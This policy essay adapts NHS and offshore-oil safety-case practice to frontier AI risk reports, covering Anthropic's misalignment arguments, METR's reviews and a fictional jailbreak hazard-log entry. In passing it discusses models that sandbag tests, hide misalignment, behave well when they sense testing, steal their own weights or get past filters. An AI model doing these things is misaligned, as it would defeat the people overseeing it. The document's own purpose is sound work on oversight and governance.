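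| Proxy tasks | With the model's help, the non-expert stays below the apprentice's level on two sets of hacking exercises | Experiments with people at each level; expert estimates | Evaluators pick exercises that the model does badly on |
| Test results | The model scored below the threshold, and the testers got the best out of it | Scores, transcripts, further training, independent review | Real attackers have better data; the model underperforms on purpose |

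The exercises are "capture the flag" challenges, in which the organisers hide a string of characters in a flawed computer system. Participants must exploit the flaw to retrieve the string, so a program can mark their answers. Suppose non-experts with only a search engine solve 10 exercises out of 100, and apprentices solve 40. The claim holds if non-experts using the model solve 25, because the model has helped them without raising them to apprentice level, but it fails if they solve 45.

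Even a score of 25 is reassuring only if the exercises resemble an attack on a real power station and the testers tried hard enough to get a high score, by giving the model tools, rewriting the prompts many times and perhaps training it further on similar problems. A dangerous model could get a low score if the testers entered each question only once.

Goemans and colleagues test the easiest attacks, reasoning that a model that cannot help with those is unlikely to help with harder ones. This works if tasks that are harder for people are generally harder for models too. It could mislead if a model failed some beginners' exercises but excelled at one specialised task.

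The branch on new kinds of attack is weaker. A developer cannot write an exercise for an attack that nobody has thought of, so it instead promises to watch for such attacks, revise the safety case and take the model offline in an emergency. These promises are sensible but give no evidence about what the model can do. Feakins and colleagues object that this branch attaches evidence directly to a claim without the argument that should connect them. Goemans and colleagues themselves note that a developer has strong incentives not to withdraw a product.

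They also acknowledge that they treat each claim as either true or false. If a conclusion depended on ten independent claims, each 95% likely to be true, the chance that all ten were true would be about 60%. They suggest attaching probabilities to the claims in future work. Unlike Buhl's sketch, their template sets no numerical limit on risk, because they doubt that anyone could reliably connect test scores to such a number.

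### When the model can do it

The template requires the model to lack the dangerous skill even without safeguards. That was a plausible claim about many models in 2024. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed in July 2026 that models had got into real organisations' systems during cyber tests.

Developers' release decisions are further evidence of this. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes two forms of one underlying model. Anybody can use Fable, which has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Organisations that do legitimate work in those fields can apply for Mythos, which has looser safeguards. Anthropic had released version 5.1 in the same two forms. It would have little need for this arrangement if it could show that the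 model was no help to hackers.

The template's claim is probably false for such a model, and better testing cannot change that, so the developer has to argue from safeguards instead. The argument differs between the model's two forms. The developer must show that Fable's safeguards withstand misuse by anyone with an account, and that Mythos's application process keeps attackers out and approved organisations do not let outsiders gain access.

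Evidence that a safeguard works can also go out of date as soon as somebody publishes a way round it, even if the safeguard passed every test. Evidence that a model lacks a skill usually holds until somebody gives the model better tools or further training.

### From safety case to risk report

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025) assessed whether the company's own models might act against it, for instance by tampering with safety experiments or stealing their own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). It found a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk that such actions would contribute substantially to a later catastrophe.

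Bowman (2025) explained in *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* that the team avoided the term "safety case" in its document because, in other fields, the term tends to imply rigorous methods and decades of failure statistics, which AI safety does not have. NHS safety cases often have neither, so the term may imply less than Bowman thought.

The team had planned to argue that the model was not capable enough to do serious damage, that it did not intend to do any, and that people would stop it if it tried. None of these three arguments was strong enough alone. Bowman said that without monitoring, models could already "do a lot of quite scary things". The evidence of the model's good intentions could not rule out a rare lapse, and no developer yet had all the monitoring it needed.

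The team instead listed nine routes to catastrophe and made a few dozen small claims. For each route, it wrote a couple of pages on why the relevant claims added up to a low risk. Most of the work was asking hundreds of people what would happen if the model did something odd, including who would see it, whom they would tell and how quickly anyone would respond. The team found a file-permissions problem that nobody had been tracking, although the arguments about two or three of the routes depended on it. The hospital teams in Safer Clinical Systems had learned about their wards in a similar way.

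The work took about six months. Claude Opus 4, the main model in the report, was released in May, five months before publication, so the finished argument could not have influenced the decision to release it.

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, around regular Risk Reports. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* welcomed the extra transparency but noted that the reports still depend largely on the company's own account of itself. In its April report on a model called Mythos Preview, Anthropic rated the risk "very low, but higher than for previous models". By August it had raised its rating from very low to low.

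### The August 2026 Risk Report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) covers the period to 15 July. It deals mainly with Mythos 5 and an internal system called Model 2, which the company has no plan to release, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). The report covers three threat models: misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, AI that automates research and development, and chemical and biological weapons. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* criticises the omission of cyberattacks.

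The section on misalignment, meaning AI that pursues aims its developer did not intend, has the most explicit argument. It consists of eight claims, most of them with a rough degree of likelihood:

| Claims | Content |
|---|---|
| 1 | The models are unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly |
| 2 | The expected harm from misalignment that Anthropic already knows about is low |
| 3 and 4 | Severe hidden misalignment across all settings is very unlikely, and the expected harm from misalignment that appears only in some contexts is low |
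| 5 and 6 | Safeguards are likely, or at least somewhat likely, to prevent a catastrophe if one of these judgements is wrong |
| 7 | The list of threats is sufficient |
| 8 | The risk that somebody has deliberately engineered a misaligned model is low |

Anthropic offers four kinds of evidence for the third claim. Experience with earlier models and the company's alignment tests each suggest that severe hidden misalignment is "unlikely". Experiments with deliberately corrupted training and an examination of how the company trained these particular models suggest only that it is "somewhat unlikely". Anthropic concludes from all four together that such misalignment is "very unlikely".

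Several moderate pieces of evidence can justify a stronger conclusion if they are independent, but these may not be. A model that could tell when it was being tested might behave well in Anthropic's tests, and an earlier model that did the same would have left a misleadingly good record. Anthropic lists this awareness as a limitation. The others are that the models may be better at acting covertly than it believes, that abilities and behaviour may change suddenly as models grow, and that context-dependent misalignment may be harder to find and more harmful than it expects.

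Claim 7 improves on the cyber template, which had no evidence for several of its assumptions about completeness. The August report also includes an assessment of the argument by Claude, the company's own model. Claude may well find mistakes, but it is not an independent reviewer, because the document is about whether Claude itself can be trusted.

Anthropic raised its rating of the overall misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", and Axios reports that Anthropic gave recent cybersecurity incidents as a reason. Anthropic also disclosed a large control failure. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the filters were off for those chats over eleven months. An argument that relied on the filters would have been wrong about all of those chats, however well the filters performed in tests.

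### Right conclusions, weak arguments

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has tended to accept Anthropic's conclusions while criticising the reasoning. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the claim in Anthropic's February report that its models posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automated research. METR agreed, but it relied on later evidence, including its own tests, and would probably have disagreed based on the report's evidence alone.

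METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) reached a similar conclusion about the August report. The review agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research, a threshold that is useful only if people can tell when a model has crossed it.

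The dispute continued in November, when Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 with a system card, which reports test results and updates the August assessment. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) tentatively agrees that the misalignment risk is still low but objects to the decision that the model had not crossed the threshold for automated research. He cites a METR estimate that AI was speeding up research at Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and perhaps as much as 3. METR itself thought Mythos 5.2 probably could not fully automate AI research, but was not certain.

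Anthropic decided that the model was below its higher biology threshold. In one exercise with bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria, 13 of 16 participants reported that they could not have finished the task in 16 hours without the model. However, no team's plan has yet scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz agrees with Anthropic's decision but wants to know which result would have put the model above the threshold, a complaint that applies to more than the biology tests.

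The criteria have also changed. The August report lists updated thresholds for both automated research and novel weapons among the policy changes since the previous report. Anthropic's policy web page lists five versions between February and July 2026. There may have been good reasons for each revision, such as flaws in the old thresholds. But an outsider comparing two reports has to check whether the model, the test or the threshold changed.

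### Who approves the documents

Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation. The chief executive or their delegate then decides whether to release the model and accepts the residual risk, much as Top Management does under DCB0160. A board committee oversees the process.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework comes closest to requiring a safety case by name. Under its 2025 versions, a model that reaches a listed critical capability level needs a safety case before general release, and internal governance bodies judge whether the case is adequate.

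The 2025 versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy gave the final decision to the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer, who had to inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that appoints some of the directors. The current policy centres on Risk Reports, in which Anthropic does its own weighing of benefits and risks and promises to explain whether it believes a model's benefits to the world justify its risks. Goemans and colleagues left benefits out of their template because they assumed that somebody outside the developer would already have weighed them when setting the acceptable level of risk.

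### Outside reviewers and their terms

METR published three reviews of Anthropic's work within three weeks in autumn 2026, each on different terms. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe their review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, as relatively lightweight.

| Date | Subject | What METR could see | Anthropic's power over the text |
|---|---|---|---|
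| 20 October | Misalignment section of the August report | The internal version of the report only | Could veto publication or redact; made no redactions |
| 5 November | Automated research section of the August report | A private version and extensive other internal data | Could redact non-public information; METR could disclose that it had |
| 9 November | Mythos 5.2's research abilities | The model, through its programming interface, and some company information | Could review and edit METR's draft; METR approved the final text |

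METR reviewed all three, but the reviews differed greatly in what they could detect. The October reviewers could find gaps in the reasoning but had no way to discover a fact that the company had left out. The November reviewers of the research section had a much better chance of discovering such an omission.

Independent evaluators' access has been improving. In October 2026 Anthropic announced, in *An update on independent evaluators*, that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's and that it could not veto their reports, only make narrow redactions. In November OpenAI published *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. These organisations publish independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

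An embedded evaluator can ask an engineer whether a monitoring system was switched on last month, instead of relying on a sentence in a report. But the company still chooses its evaluators and decides how long they stay. The evaluators can publish a damaging finding, which may be a strong deterrent. Unlike Wilkinson's offshore regulator, which could close the platform, they cannot stop a release.

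### What the law requires

The European Union comes closest to requiring a frontier safety case. Its AI Act obliges providers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce "systemic" risks and report serious incidents. Companies can show that they comply by signing the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of 2025, as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have done. Before putting a model on the market, a signatory sends the European Commission's AI Office a Model Report, in which it must explain why the risks are acceptable and under what conditions that justification would no longer hold.

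A Model Report is effectively a safety case, although it isn't called one. The European Commission has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules on these models since 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The public may see only a summary of a Model Report, so outsiders will find it hard to judge its arguments.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to disclose safety information but not to argue that their models are safe enough. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and, with each new frontier model, a summary of their risk assessments and of any part that outside evaluators played. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state, and a violation carries a penalty of up to $1 million. New York has passed a similar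 law, the RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027.

### Starting the argument too late

Feakins and colleagues argue that a safety case based on tests of a finished model justifies its release after the fact. Clymer and colleagues, for example, wrote about a "deployment window", the period for which a developer approves a system.

Feakins and colleagues want the argument to begin before training and continue until the developer retires the model. Before anyone built a new design, for example, managers would consider whether it might hide the model's reasoning from the people overseeing it. A developer worried about weapons would explain what it removed from the training data.

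One sketch of how this could work covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Filtering is imperfect, so some dangerous knowledge will remain in the training data. The developer therefore trains the model on human preferences so that it refuses harmful requests. Some requests still get through, so the developer also teaches the model to reason about safety rules before answering. Training on human preferences can also make a model more inclined to flatter its users, and a named risk owner has to decide whether to accept that risk. PRSB's hazard list had the same pattern, with one control leading to the next hazard.

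Another question is when a flaw becomes a hazard. If a developer has given a model slightly the wrong goal, it would be odd to call this a hazard only once thousands of deaths were foreseeable. A hazard log would include the flaw from the start, and its rating could change later. The log would also include lesser harms that a safety case about catastrophes leaves out.

Feakins and colleagues are less convincing on extreme risks. If extinction counts as infinitely severe, then even a tiny chance of it is an infinite risk, a problem they suggest ALARP could solve. But no finite cost could be grossly disproportionate to an infinite risk, so ALARP would never let the developer stop reducing it. To use ALARP, the developer would still have to put a finite value on the loss.

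The criticism of timing fits the pilot report very well. It is somewhat harsh on the cyber template, which includes monitoring after release and under which later safety cases were expected to inform decisions about training. The criticism also applies only partly to the August report, which covers models in internal use and describes a review before internal deployment. One of that report's supporting claims is about how the company trained the models, which is the kind of evidence Feakins and colleagues ask for.

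That claim is also one of the weakest, since the training process makes hidden misalignment only "somewhat unlikely", while the tests on the trained models make it "unlikely". An aircraft engineer can explain why a thicker spar makes a wing stronger, but AI developers understand much less about how a training decision affects a model's later behaviour. Starting the argument earlier would therefore not by itself make it strong. Feakins and colleagues fill the evidence boxes in their diagram with published research, not results from developing one system, so nobody has yet seen their approach applied in full to a frontier model.

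### Whether arguing for safety harms judgement

Greenblatt (2025), in *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases*, makes a different objection, which is that asking researchers to argue that a model is safe will lead them to look for reasons to believe it, and their employer will want the document to make the company look good. Greenblatt also expects that a company unable to write a good safety case would release the model anyway, so the researchers would have distorted their judgement without gaining any power to stop the release.

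He would have companies publish the strongest evidence on both sides. A report would cover incidents, broken commitments, what employees think about the danger, and risks that the company lacks the evidence to rule out. It would not have to end with a claim about the level of risk. Ideally, outsiders with the same access as employees would write it, and other experts without financial ties to the company would check the report and its redactions.

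Greenblatt himself gives the main reply, which concerns the burden of proof. Evidence about advanced AI will probably be sparse, and companies can avoid looking for bad news. A risk report might then find no compelling evidence of danger, which sounds like permission to go ahead, whereas under a safety case regime the same lack of evidence means the company has failed to show that its model is safe, and that sounds like a reason to stop.

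He accepts that developers should bear the burden, but doubts that a poor safety case would alarm anyone enough to halt a release. The NHS record supports his doubt, since most deployments in the 2025 audit had no safety case and hospitals used the software anyway. He would still let a company include a safety case in its risk report for others to criticise, and he thinks developers should announce when they can no longer argue convincingly for a high degree of safety.

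Feakins and colleagues reply that his complaint is about paper safety. They argue that a proper safety case gathers evidence about risk throughout development, much as he wants. This answers part of the objection. A team that has looked for hazards for two years will know more than one that starts a month before launch, but it will also have more of its own work to defend.

Clymer and colleagues had suggested another remedy, that reviewers read a "risk case", which argues that the system is dangerous, alongside the safety case. Feakins and colleagues object that the Ministry of Defence has considered and rejected risk cases, and that their inventors meant them to replace safety cases, not accompany them. That history is a reason for caution, but the pairing could still help with the bias that worries Greenblatt, because someone would be responsible for finding what the safety case team missed.

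Anthropic's documents now combine the two approaches. They use Greenblatt's title and disclose embarrassing facts, such as the missing filters, but they also build a structured argument for a favourable rating, which he wanted to avoid. METR found the February evidence inadequate, which suggests that changing the title did not remove the problem. However, the more critical rating in August shows that the company can report bad news about itself.

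The two formats also differ in timing, as a commenter on Greenblatt's essay noted. A safety case usually accompanies a new release, while a company can publish a risk report at any time. Model 2 was already in use inside Anthropic when the August report assessed it, and a safety case written only for release might never have covered it.

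## NHS practices that would carry over

Someone has to find the hazards, decide what is acceptable and check the safeguards, whether an AI developer calls its document a safety case or a risk report. Six practices from the NHS scheme would help with this work, with some adaptation for frontier models. The NHS evidence for them is one-sided, because it mostly shows what went wrong where people skipped a step.

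### One hazard log across releases

Developers tend to write a new set of safety documents for each model, so a reader has to compare two long reports to find out what happened to an old problem. A single hazard log would have an entry for each hazard, with a named owner and a status, and developers would update the entry with each release. Feakins and colleagues think AI developers are well placed to do this because they already publish test results, system cards and posts about safety concerns. They add that developers could use a tracking system linked to the log to assign the work of reducing each risk.

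PRSB's *CIS Clinical Safety Case update 1.8* (2026) is a good example of a long-lived safety case. It covers the Core Information Standard, which defines what a shared health and care record should contain. PRSB wrote the first draft in July 2019 and was still updating the document in April 2026, with a history of who changed what. According to the NHS page on the standard, hazard 16 was first rated 4, reviewers lowered it to 3 after changes to the items on sex and gender, and controls reduced it to 2. Because PRSB updated the existing safety case instead of starting afresh, readers can see the earlier ratings as well as the latest one.

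Under Ministry of Defence guidance, a log should describe the system and its scope of use, explain how the team evaluated each hazard, and either recommend further action or record why the remaining risk is acceptable.

The entry below follows that pattern for one hazard of a frontier model, a jailbreak, which is a way of wording requests that gets round the model's refusals. **It is an illustration: the model, the people and all the results are fictional.**

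| Field | Illustrative entry |
|---|---|
| Hazard | H-014: after a jailbreak, the model gives a user working help with a cyberattack |
| System and scope | Model X, version 3; planned public release through an app and a programming interface |
| Causes | The model has the skill; refusal training misses some phrasings; the filter misses requests split across several chats |
| Harm | Attackers shut down a hospital, a water company or another essential service |
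| Initial risk | Severity catastrophic, likelihood medium |
| Controls | A: refusal training. B: a filter on requests and answers. C: suspension of accounts after repeated warnings |
| Does each control exist? | A and B: yes, everywhere. C: in the app only |
| Does each control work? | In 1,000 hours, outside testers got past A and B on 3 of 50 tasks. C: untested |
| Acceptance criterion | Set on 2 March, before testing: no more than 1 of 50 tasks in 1,000 hours |
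| Residual risk | Severity catastrophic, likelihood low; criterion not met |
| Status | Open; no public release |
| Actions | Extend C to the programming interface and test it; retrain B on the three successful methods; retest A and B with new testers by 15 June |
| Owner | Head of misuse safeguards |
| Approver | Safety officer, a chartered engineer; approved this entry on 20 May |
| Risk acceptance | On 21 May the chief executive accepted the risk for 12 vetted organisations that use the model to find flaws in their own software |
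| Passed to builders | Keep the filter on; report any suspected jailbreak within 24 hours |
| Review triggers | A published jailbreak, an attack traced to the model, a new version, or 90 days |
| History | Opened for version 1; initial likelihood raised from low to medium for version 3, which did better on hacking tests |

The first log would take a lot of work. Safehand's *What is DCB 0129?* puts a typical set of documents at more than 30,000 words, even for a product with a defined clinical purpose. Later releases should take less work, because the team would mainly be revising entries.

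Reusing a log could also be dangerous. A new frontier model may come from a new training run and behave differently from its predecessor, so people might rely on an old rating for a model that nobody has tested. Inherited text is also easy to accept without thinking, as in PRSB's referral report. The developer can deal with this by carrying over the hazards, causes and history but resetting every rating and test result to "untested". It would also have to define the columns once for all its teams. NHS organisations have not managed this, as Safehand's *Review of the DCB 0129/0160 standards part 6* (2025) complains, but it should be easier for one company than for hundreds of trusts.

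### Criteria before results

In the illustration, the team set a limit of one task out of 50 in March. The result in May was three, and by then it was too late to decide that three was good enough. Frontier developers' actual thresholds have been less stable.

Older industries often set a safety target first. Feakins and colleagues describe "safety integrity levels", under which a risk assessment determines how much risk reduction a system needs before engineers work out how to achieve it. They also cite research by OpenAI and Apollo Research in which a training method cut scheming, where a model covertly pursues its own aims, from over 10% to under 1%. That is a large improvement, but without a target nobody can say whether under 1% is low enough.

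The NHS requires projects to set criteria for judging risk at the start, and these have made some shortfalls visible. In the Core Information Standard, 15 hazards initially scored 3 or more. According to the NHS page, six still scored 3 after controls, which is classed as undesirable under the criteria. The standard was published anyway, but any reader can see which six hazards fell short, and a supplier can ask why.

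Writing a criterion takes little effort, but testing against it can take a lot of work and, more seriously for the developer, cause a missed launch date. Suppose a developer promises that fewer than one in 1,000 jailbreak attempts will succeed. To be 95% confident of that, its testers would need to see about 3,000 attempts in a row fail, and those attempts would have to be independent and typical of what real attackers do.

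Developers could reasonably object to fixing criteria before testing, because AI tests go out of date quickly. A criterion written in January may rely on a test that every new model passes by June, and holding to it could block a safe model or let through a dangerous one. Developers should therefore be free to change a criterion if they record the date, the reason and whether they had already seen the results. They should also report the model's results under both the old and new criteria, so that outsiders can tell whether the model improved or the criterion changed.

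### Writer, approver and risk owner

The team that builds the safeguards would write the hazard log entry and the safety argument. A safety officer outside that team would approve them, and an executive who can fund more safeguards would accept the residual risk. Some developers already reserve the final decision for the chief executive, but they lack an approver who answers to a professional body independent of the company.

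The NHS itself separates these roles imperfectly, since Clinical Safety Officers (CSOs) often help write the documents they approve. PRSB planned more steps for the Core Information Standard. According to an NHS page, NHS Digital's clinical safety team and PRSB's assurance committee would both approve the safety case. The CSO would hand it to PRSB's clinical director, who would own it until ownership passed to NHS Digital along with the residual risks. The outside review led to at least one change. After comments from NHS Digital's safety group in September 2019, PRSB added advice on all the standard's risks and on the "sex" field, which reached the people who had to build the software. A single edit is weak evidence of the review's value.

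An approver and a few staff would cost little compared with training a frontier model. Finding a professional body would be harder, because AI safety has no equivalent of the General Medical Council and no settled body of knowledge on which to examine people.

Chartered engineers are the nearest substitute in Britain, because their institutions have codes of conduct and can expel members. Expulsion would hurt a software engineer less than a doctor, since most software engineers can work without being registered. A government could close much of that gap by allowing only registered people to approve a frontier safety case. It could also require developers to tell the regulator whenever they replace an approver, and protect staff who report concerns. Offshore oil companies and workers seem open to such protection. *Post Implementation Review (PIR) of The Offshore Installations (Offshore Safety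 Directive)* (Burger, 2019) found general support for making confidential reporting of safety concerns a legal requirement.

### A written handover to the companies that build on the model

A company that builds a note-taking tool on a frontier model needs to know which problems the model's developer has left unsolved. The developer could write one handover document for each model, listing every open hazard, the evidence about it and the control it expects the builder to supply. For example, the developer might warn that the model sometimes drops details from long transcripts, and that the builder should measure this in medical conversations because the developer has not. The document would also state how much notice the developer will give before changing or withdrawing the model.

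The NHS's *An overview of the CDS API Implementation Guide Clinical Safety Case Report* concerns a guide for companies that connect their products to clinical decision support, which is software that helps staff decide what care a patient needs. Hospitals don't install the guide, but the NHS still produced a safety case and hazard log for it under DCB0129, and used what it learned to shape both the guide and the checks that a product conforms to it.

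But handovers have also passed on risks without ensuring that anyone would control them. The Royal College of Physicians' *Record standards safety case* (2015) described residual risk as "transferred (with guidance) to the implementers" and stressed that the guidance should become a set of requirements. Four years later, PRSB still only hoped this would happen. The hospital in Felicity's case may not have been able to control the hazard the maker had left to it.

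For each hazard the developer hands over, the builder should therefore either say how it will control the hazard or send it back, and the developer should keep the hazard open until the builder replies. Britain's railways once had a stricter version, in which the company that controlled the track reviewed and approved the train operators' safety cases. Sujan and colleagues suggest that this may have made companies commit the resources that cooperation needed. NHS England's *Clinical Safety*, a set of requirements for suppliers, also requires safety documents to be good enough for the deploying organisation to make an informed risk assessment.

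A developer can write one document for all its customers, which takes fairly little work. Reading the customers' answers takes more, and a developer with 100,000 business customers could do it only for risky uses such as medicine or power supply.

A developer's lawyers would probably want the document to list every conceivable failure, so that the developer could blame the builder for any of them. The regulator could discourage this by requiring test results for each item, or an admission that there are none. It could also bar developers from passing on responsibility for hazards that a builder cannot control, such as an unannounced change to the model. Details of working jailbreaks would have to go in a confidential annex, because attackers would also read the document.

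### After an incident, asking whether the argument still holds

After an incident, the developer would list the affected claims in its safety case and record whether each is still true. For instance, once Anthropic learned that its bioweapon filters had been off for contractors' chats, it would have had to withdraw any claim that the filters covered all use of its models and reconsider every conclusion that relied on that claim.

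The paper log on Felicity's ward and the slow alert about penicillamine suggest that a reporting system achieves little if nobody has to respond.

Offshore operators have to reconsider their safety cases even when nothing has happened. HSE's *Thorough Reviews* says these reviews are meant to give operators, workers and the regulator confidence that the safety case "continues to be fundamentally sound". HSE's *Integrity Management of FPSOs/FSUs* (2025), a guide for floating production and storage vessels, says operators should look for new knowledge from the rest of the industry as well as changes on their own installation. For an AI developer, this would mean checking its own model when a jailbreak works on a competitor's.

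The workload depends on how many reports come in. If a developer received 200 a week and spent 15 minutes on each, the work would take 50 hours a week, somewhat more than one full-time job. Serious incidents would each take far longer than 15 minutes.

If this duty fails, the most likely reason is that staff always answer "yes, it still holds". To make this less likely, the safety case could state in advance what would disprove each claim, as the review triggers in the sample entry begin to do. Outside evaluators could check a sample of the answers, starting with any team that has never found a claim to be false. The duty would not catch faults that nobody notices, such as the wrong QRISK2 scores, so developers would also need scheduled reviews.

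### Checking that a control works

A control can exist without working, like the unused dose calculator at Felicity's hospital. The offshore oil industry still has this problem after three decades of safety cases. Independent verifiers are supposed to establish that safety-critical equipment is in good condition, but HSE reported in 2025 that they often confirmed only that the operator had carried out its checks.

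An AI developer could make the same mistake by reporting that it had tested a filter without giving the results. The developer would need two kinds of test. The first would automatically send harmful test requests through every route to the model each week, including contractors' accounts and internal tools, and raise an alarm if any got through. This should detect a filter that somebody has switched off. For the second, the developer would pay skilled outsiders to try to defeat the filter while it is on. At an assumed £150 an hour, the 1,000 hours in the sample entry would cost £150,000 per round.

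Because attackers keep looking for ways past a filter, the developer should give each test result an expiry date and report how much effort it took to break the control. The person accepting the risk learns much more from "first success after 400 hours" than from "passed", and a fall to 40 hours at the next test would be an early warning.

### What a mandate would need

Developers could adopt all of this voluntarily, but the 2025 audit gives little reason to rely on them to do so, since most NHS software did not meet even the standards that officials called mandatory.

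To begin with, the NHS had no list of its health software. A public register of frontier models would be much easier to keep, because few companies make them. It should give each model's version, where it is in use, the date of its current safety case and who approved it, and it should include models that a company uses only internally. It should also record who checked the safety case and what they found, which NHS England's self-certified registry of AI note-taking suppliers does not. Publishing the documents, with sensitive details removed, would also make errors easier to find. Outsiders can find the miscounts in PRSB's referral report only because PRSB published it.

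Approvers need the paid time and training that NHS safety officers often lack, so a mandate should set minimum staffing and require developers to report the hours worked. The AI regulator would also need skilled reviewers, and offshore companies help pay for their own regulator's reviewers. When the offshore rules changed in 2015, the regulator charged about £2.6 million to assess updated safety cases for 320 installations, or roughly £8,000 each, according to Burger. The companies' own costs were about £43 million, or £134,000 each. A first frontier safety case would need far more review than these updates, but the fee rises with the amount of work and does not depend on a yearly grant.

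Somebody also has to judge the quality of safety cases. Sujan and colleagues found that safety specialists had historically given more attention to writing safety cases than to reviewing them. The nuclear regulator is an exception and has published principles and technical guides for its assessors. HSE's *Thorough review inspection guide* similarly lists what counts as satisfactory and unsatisfactory, and inspectors rate offshore operators against it. An AI regulator could do the same and also rerun a few tests of its choice from each safety case, since developers can learn to write what assessors like more easily than they can control the result of a repeated test.

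Quality checks should not reward length. Burger heard that offshore safety cases keep getting longer and less usable, and one operator described the safety case as something "that few people read". A short argument with the hazard log attached would be easier to challenge.

### Enforcement offshore after Piper Alpha

The NHS standards have had no effective enforcer, but the offshore oil industry has one. Before 1988, the Department of Energy regulated platform safety through detailed prescriptive rules. After the Piper Alpha disaster, Lord Cullen recommended a single regulator with a specialist offshore inspectorate. The government accepted all 106 of his recommendations (Barrell, 1992) and gave the job to HSE.

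The new regulations took effect in May 1993 and gave companies until the end of November 1995 to get HSE's acceptance of a safety case for each installation. After that, operating an installation without an accepted safety case was unlawful, as HSE's *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* (1995) explains. The principle still applies. Wilson's (2025) minutes of an industry meeting describe a "full permissioning regime".

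The deadline covered platforms already running. The NHS set no effective deadline for old software and accumulated "legacy debt". An AI mandate that applied only to new models would create a similar backlog of unexamined models, and people might keep using an older one because it was easier to approve.

HSE estimated that compliance had cost industry £1.2 billion to £1.4 billion by the end of 1995, at the low end of its forecast. This included repairs and improvements to installations as well as paperwork. Managers still complained about bureaucracy, and one objected to writing separate safety cases for installations of identical design. NHS trusts duplicate work in a similar way. A mandate for AI could let a developer write one core safety case for a family of models and a supplement for each version.

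It is harder to establish whether the regime made platforms safer. In HSE's evaluation, 9 of 21 companies said the regulations had directly influenced how they managed safety. Ten of the other 12 mainly credited Cullen's report, so the law's effect is hard to separate from the shock of the disaster. In the 2019 review, 20 of 21 company respondents, 12 of 14 safety representatives and 13 of 14 inspectors agreed that safety cases were the most effective way to control major hazards. This agreement is impressive, but it is the opinion of people who work within the system.

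The best statistical evidence comes from Acheampong, Phimister and Kemp, in *What Difference has the Cullen Report made?* They studied oil and gas leaks, which can lead to explosions like the one on Piper Alpha. They found that leaks fell by 3.2% a year from 1995 to 2011, or about 40% over the period, after allowing for the age, type, location and water depth of installations. Major leaks fell from about 19 a year in the late 1990s to fewer than four.

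The study attributes the fall partly to the regulator's commitment and notes that HSE was enforcing the rules "vigorously" at the time. But it had no measure of enforcement, no figures from before the regulations and no comparison group, and the trend was no longer statistically significant once the oil price was included. The year-by-year estimates show little change until 2005 and then a drop of about 40% by 2008, more than a decade after the deadline. The estimate for 2011 is nearly five times the 1995 level, which the study does not explain. The results are compatible with a regime that worked slowly, but they could also reflect better equipment or changes in how companies ran ageing fields.

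Offshore operators still need inspection after the regulator accepts their safety cases. Shortly before the thirtieth anniversary of Piper Alpha, HSE warned operators that they had come "perilously close to disaster" in recent years, as SPE reported. HSE's 2025 guide for floating vessels lists repeated delays in maintaining critical equipment and failures to follow the accepted safety case late in a vessel's life. HSE therefore keeps inspecting. It visited 13 operators between January 2022 and May 2024 and credits that programme with major safety improvements (HSE, 2025), though this is its assessment of its own work.

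An AI regulator would need the same powers to refuse permission at the start and to keep checking afterwards. It should also start collecting incident data a year or two before the safety case duty begins. Nobody can say how many leaks the offshore regime prevented, because there are no figures from before the regulations. Without earlier data, nobody could say how many incidents an AI mandate prevented either.

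## NHS practices that would fail for general-purpose models

The NHS practices that carry over are mostly about who keeps, approves and checks the records. The analysis inside an NHS safety case is harder to transfer because it relies on facts about hospital software that don't hold for frontier models. A prescribing system, for example, has one purpose and mostly familiar dangers, and few people on a ward want it to cause harm.

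### No intended use to set the limits

DCB0129 requires the manufacturer to define the intended use first so that the team can work out which mistakes matter and when to stop looking for more. For example, PRSB's workshop didn't need to discuss attacks on power stations, because a referral form can't help anyone carry one out.

The developer of a general-purpose model cannot rely on a statement of intended use to limit the safety analysis. It could give the intended use as "help with text and code", but that excludes almost nothing. A narrower definition, such as office work, would make the analysis easier but would not describe what people do with the model, because some users would still ask it about drug doses.

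*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) argues that developers have to consider foreseeable misuse as well as intended use. It finds that methods for doing so are immature, partly because a model's abilities depend on the prompt, the tools it can use and the product around it. Most organisations don't list misuse scenarios systematically.

Safety engineers can instead define the scope by threat model, starting from a severe harm and working backwards to the ways a model could contribute to it. Feakins and colleagues consider a threat model roughly equivalent to a "hazardous event" in older safety standards, so the idea is familiar to safety engineers. For an attack on a water company, the team would list the stages and ask whether the model would help at each one, and through which kind of access. The team can finish this analysis because it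 covers one harm rather than every possible use.

Threat models work well for a short list of severe harms, but they miss any harm left off the list. Anthropic's August report had no threat model for cyberattacks, although the company had disclosed in July that its models had got into real organisations' systems.

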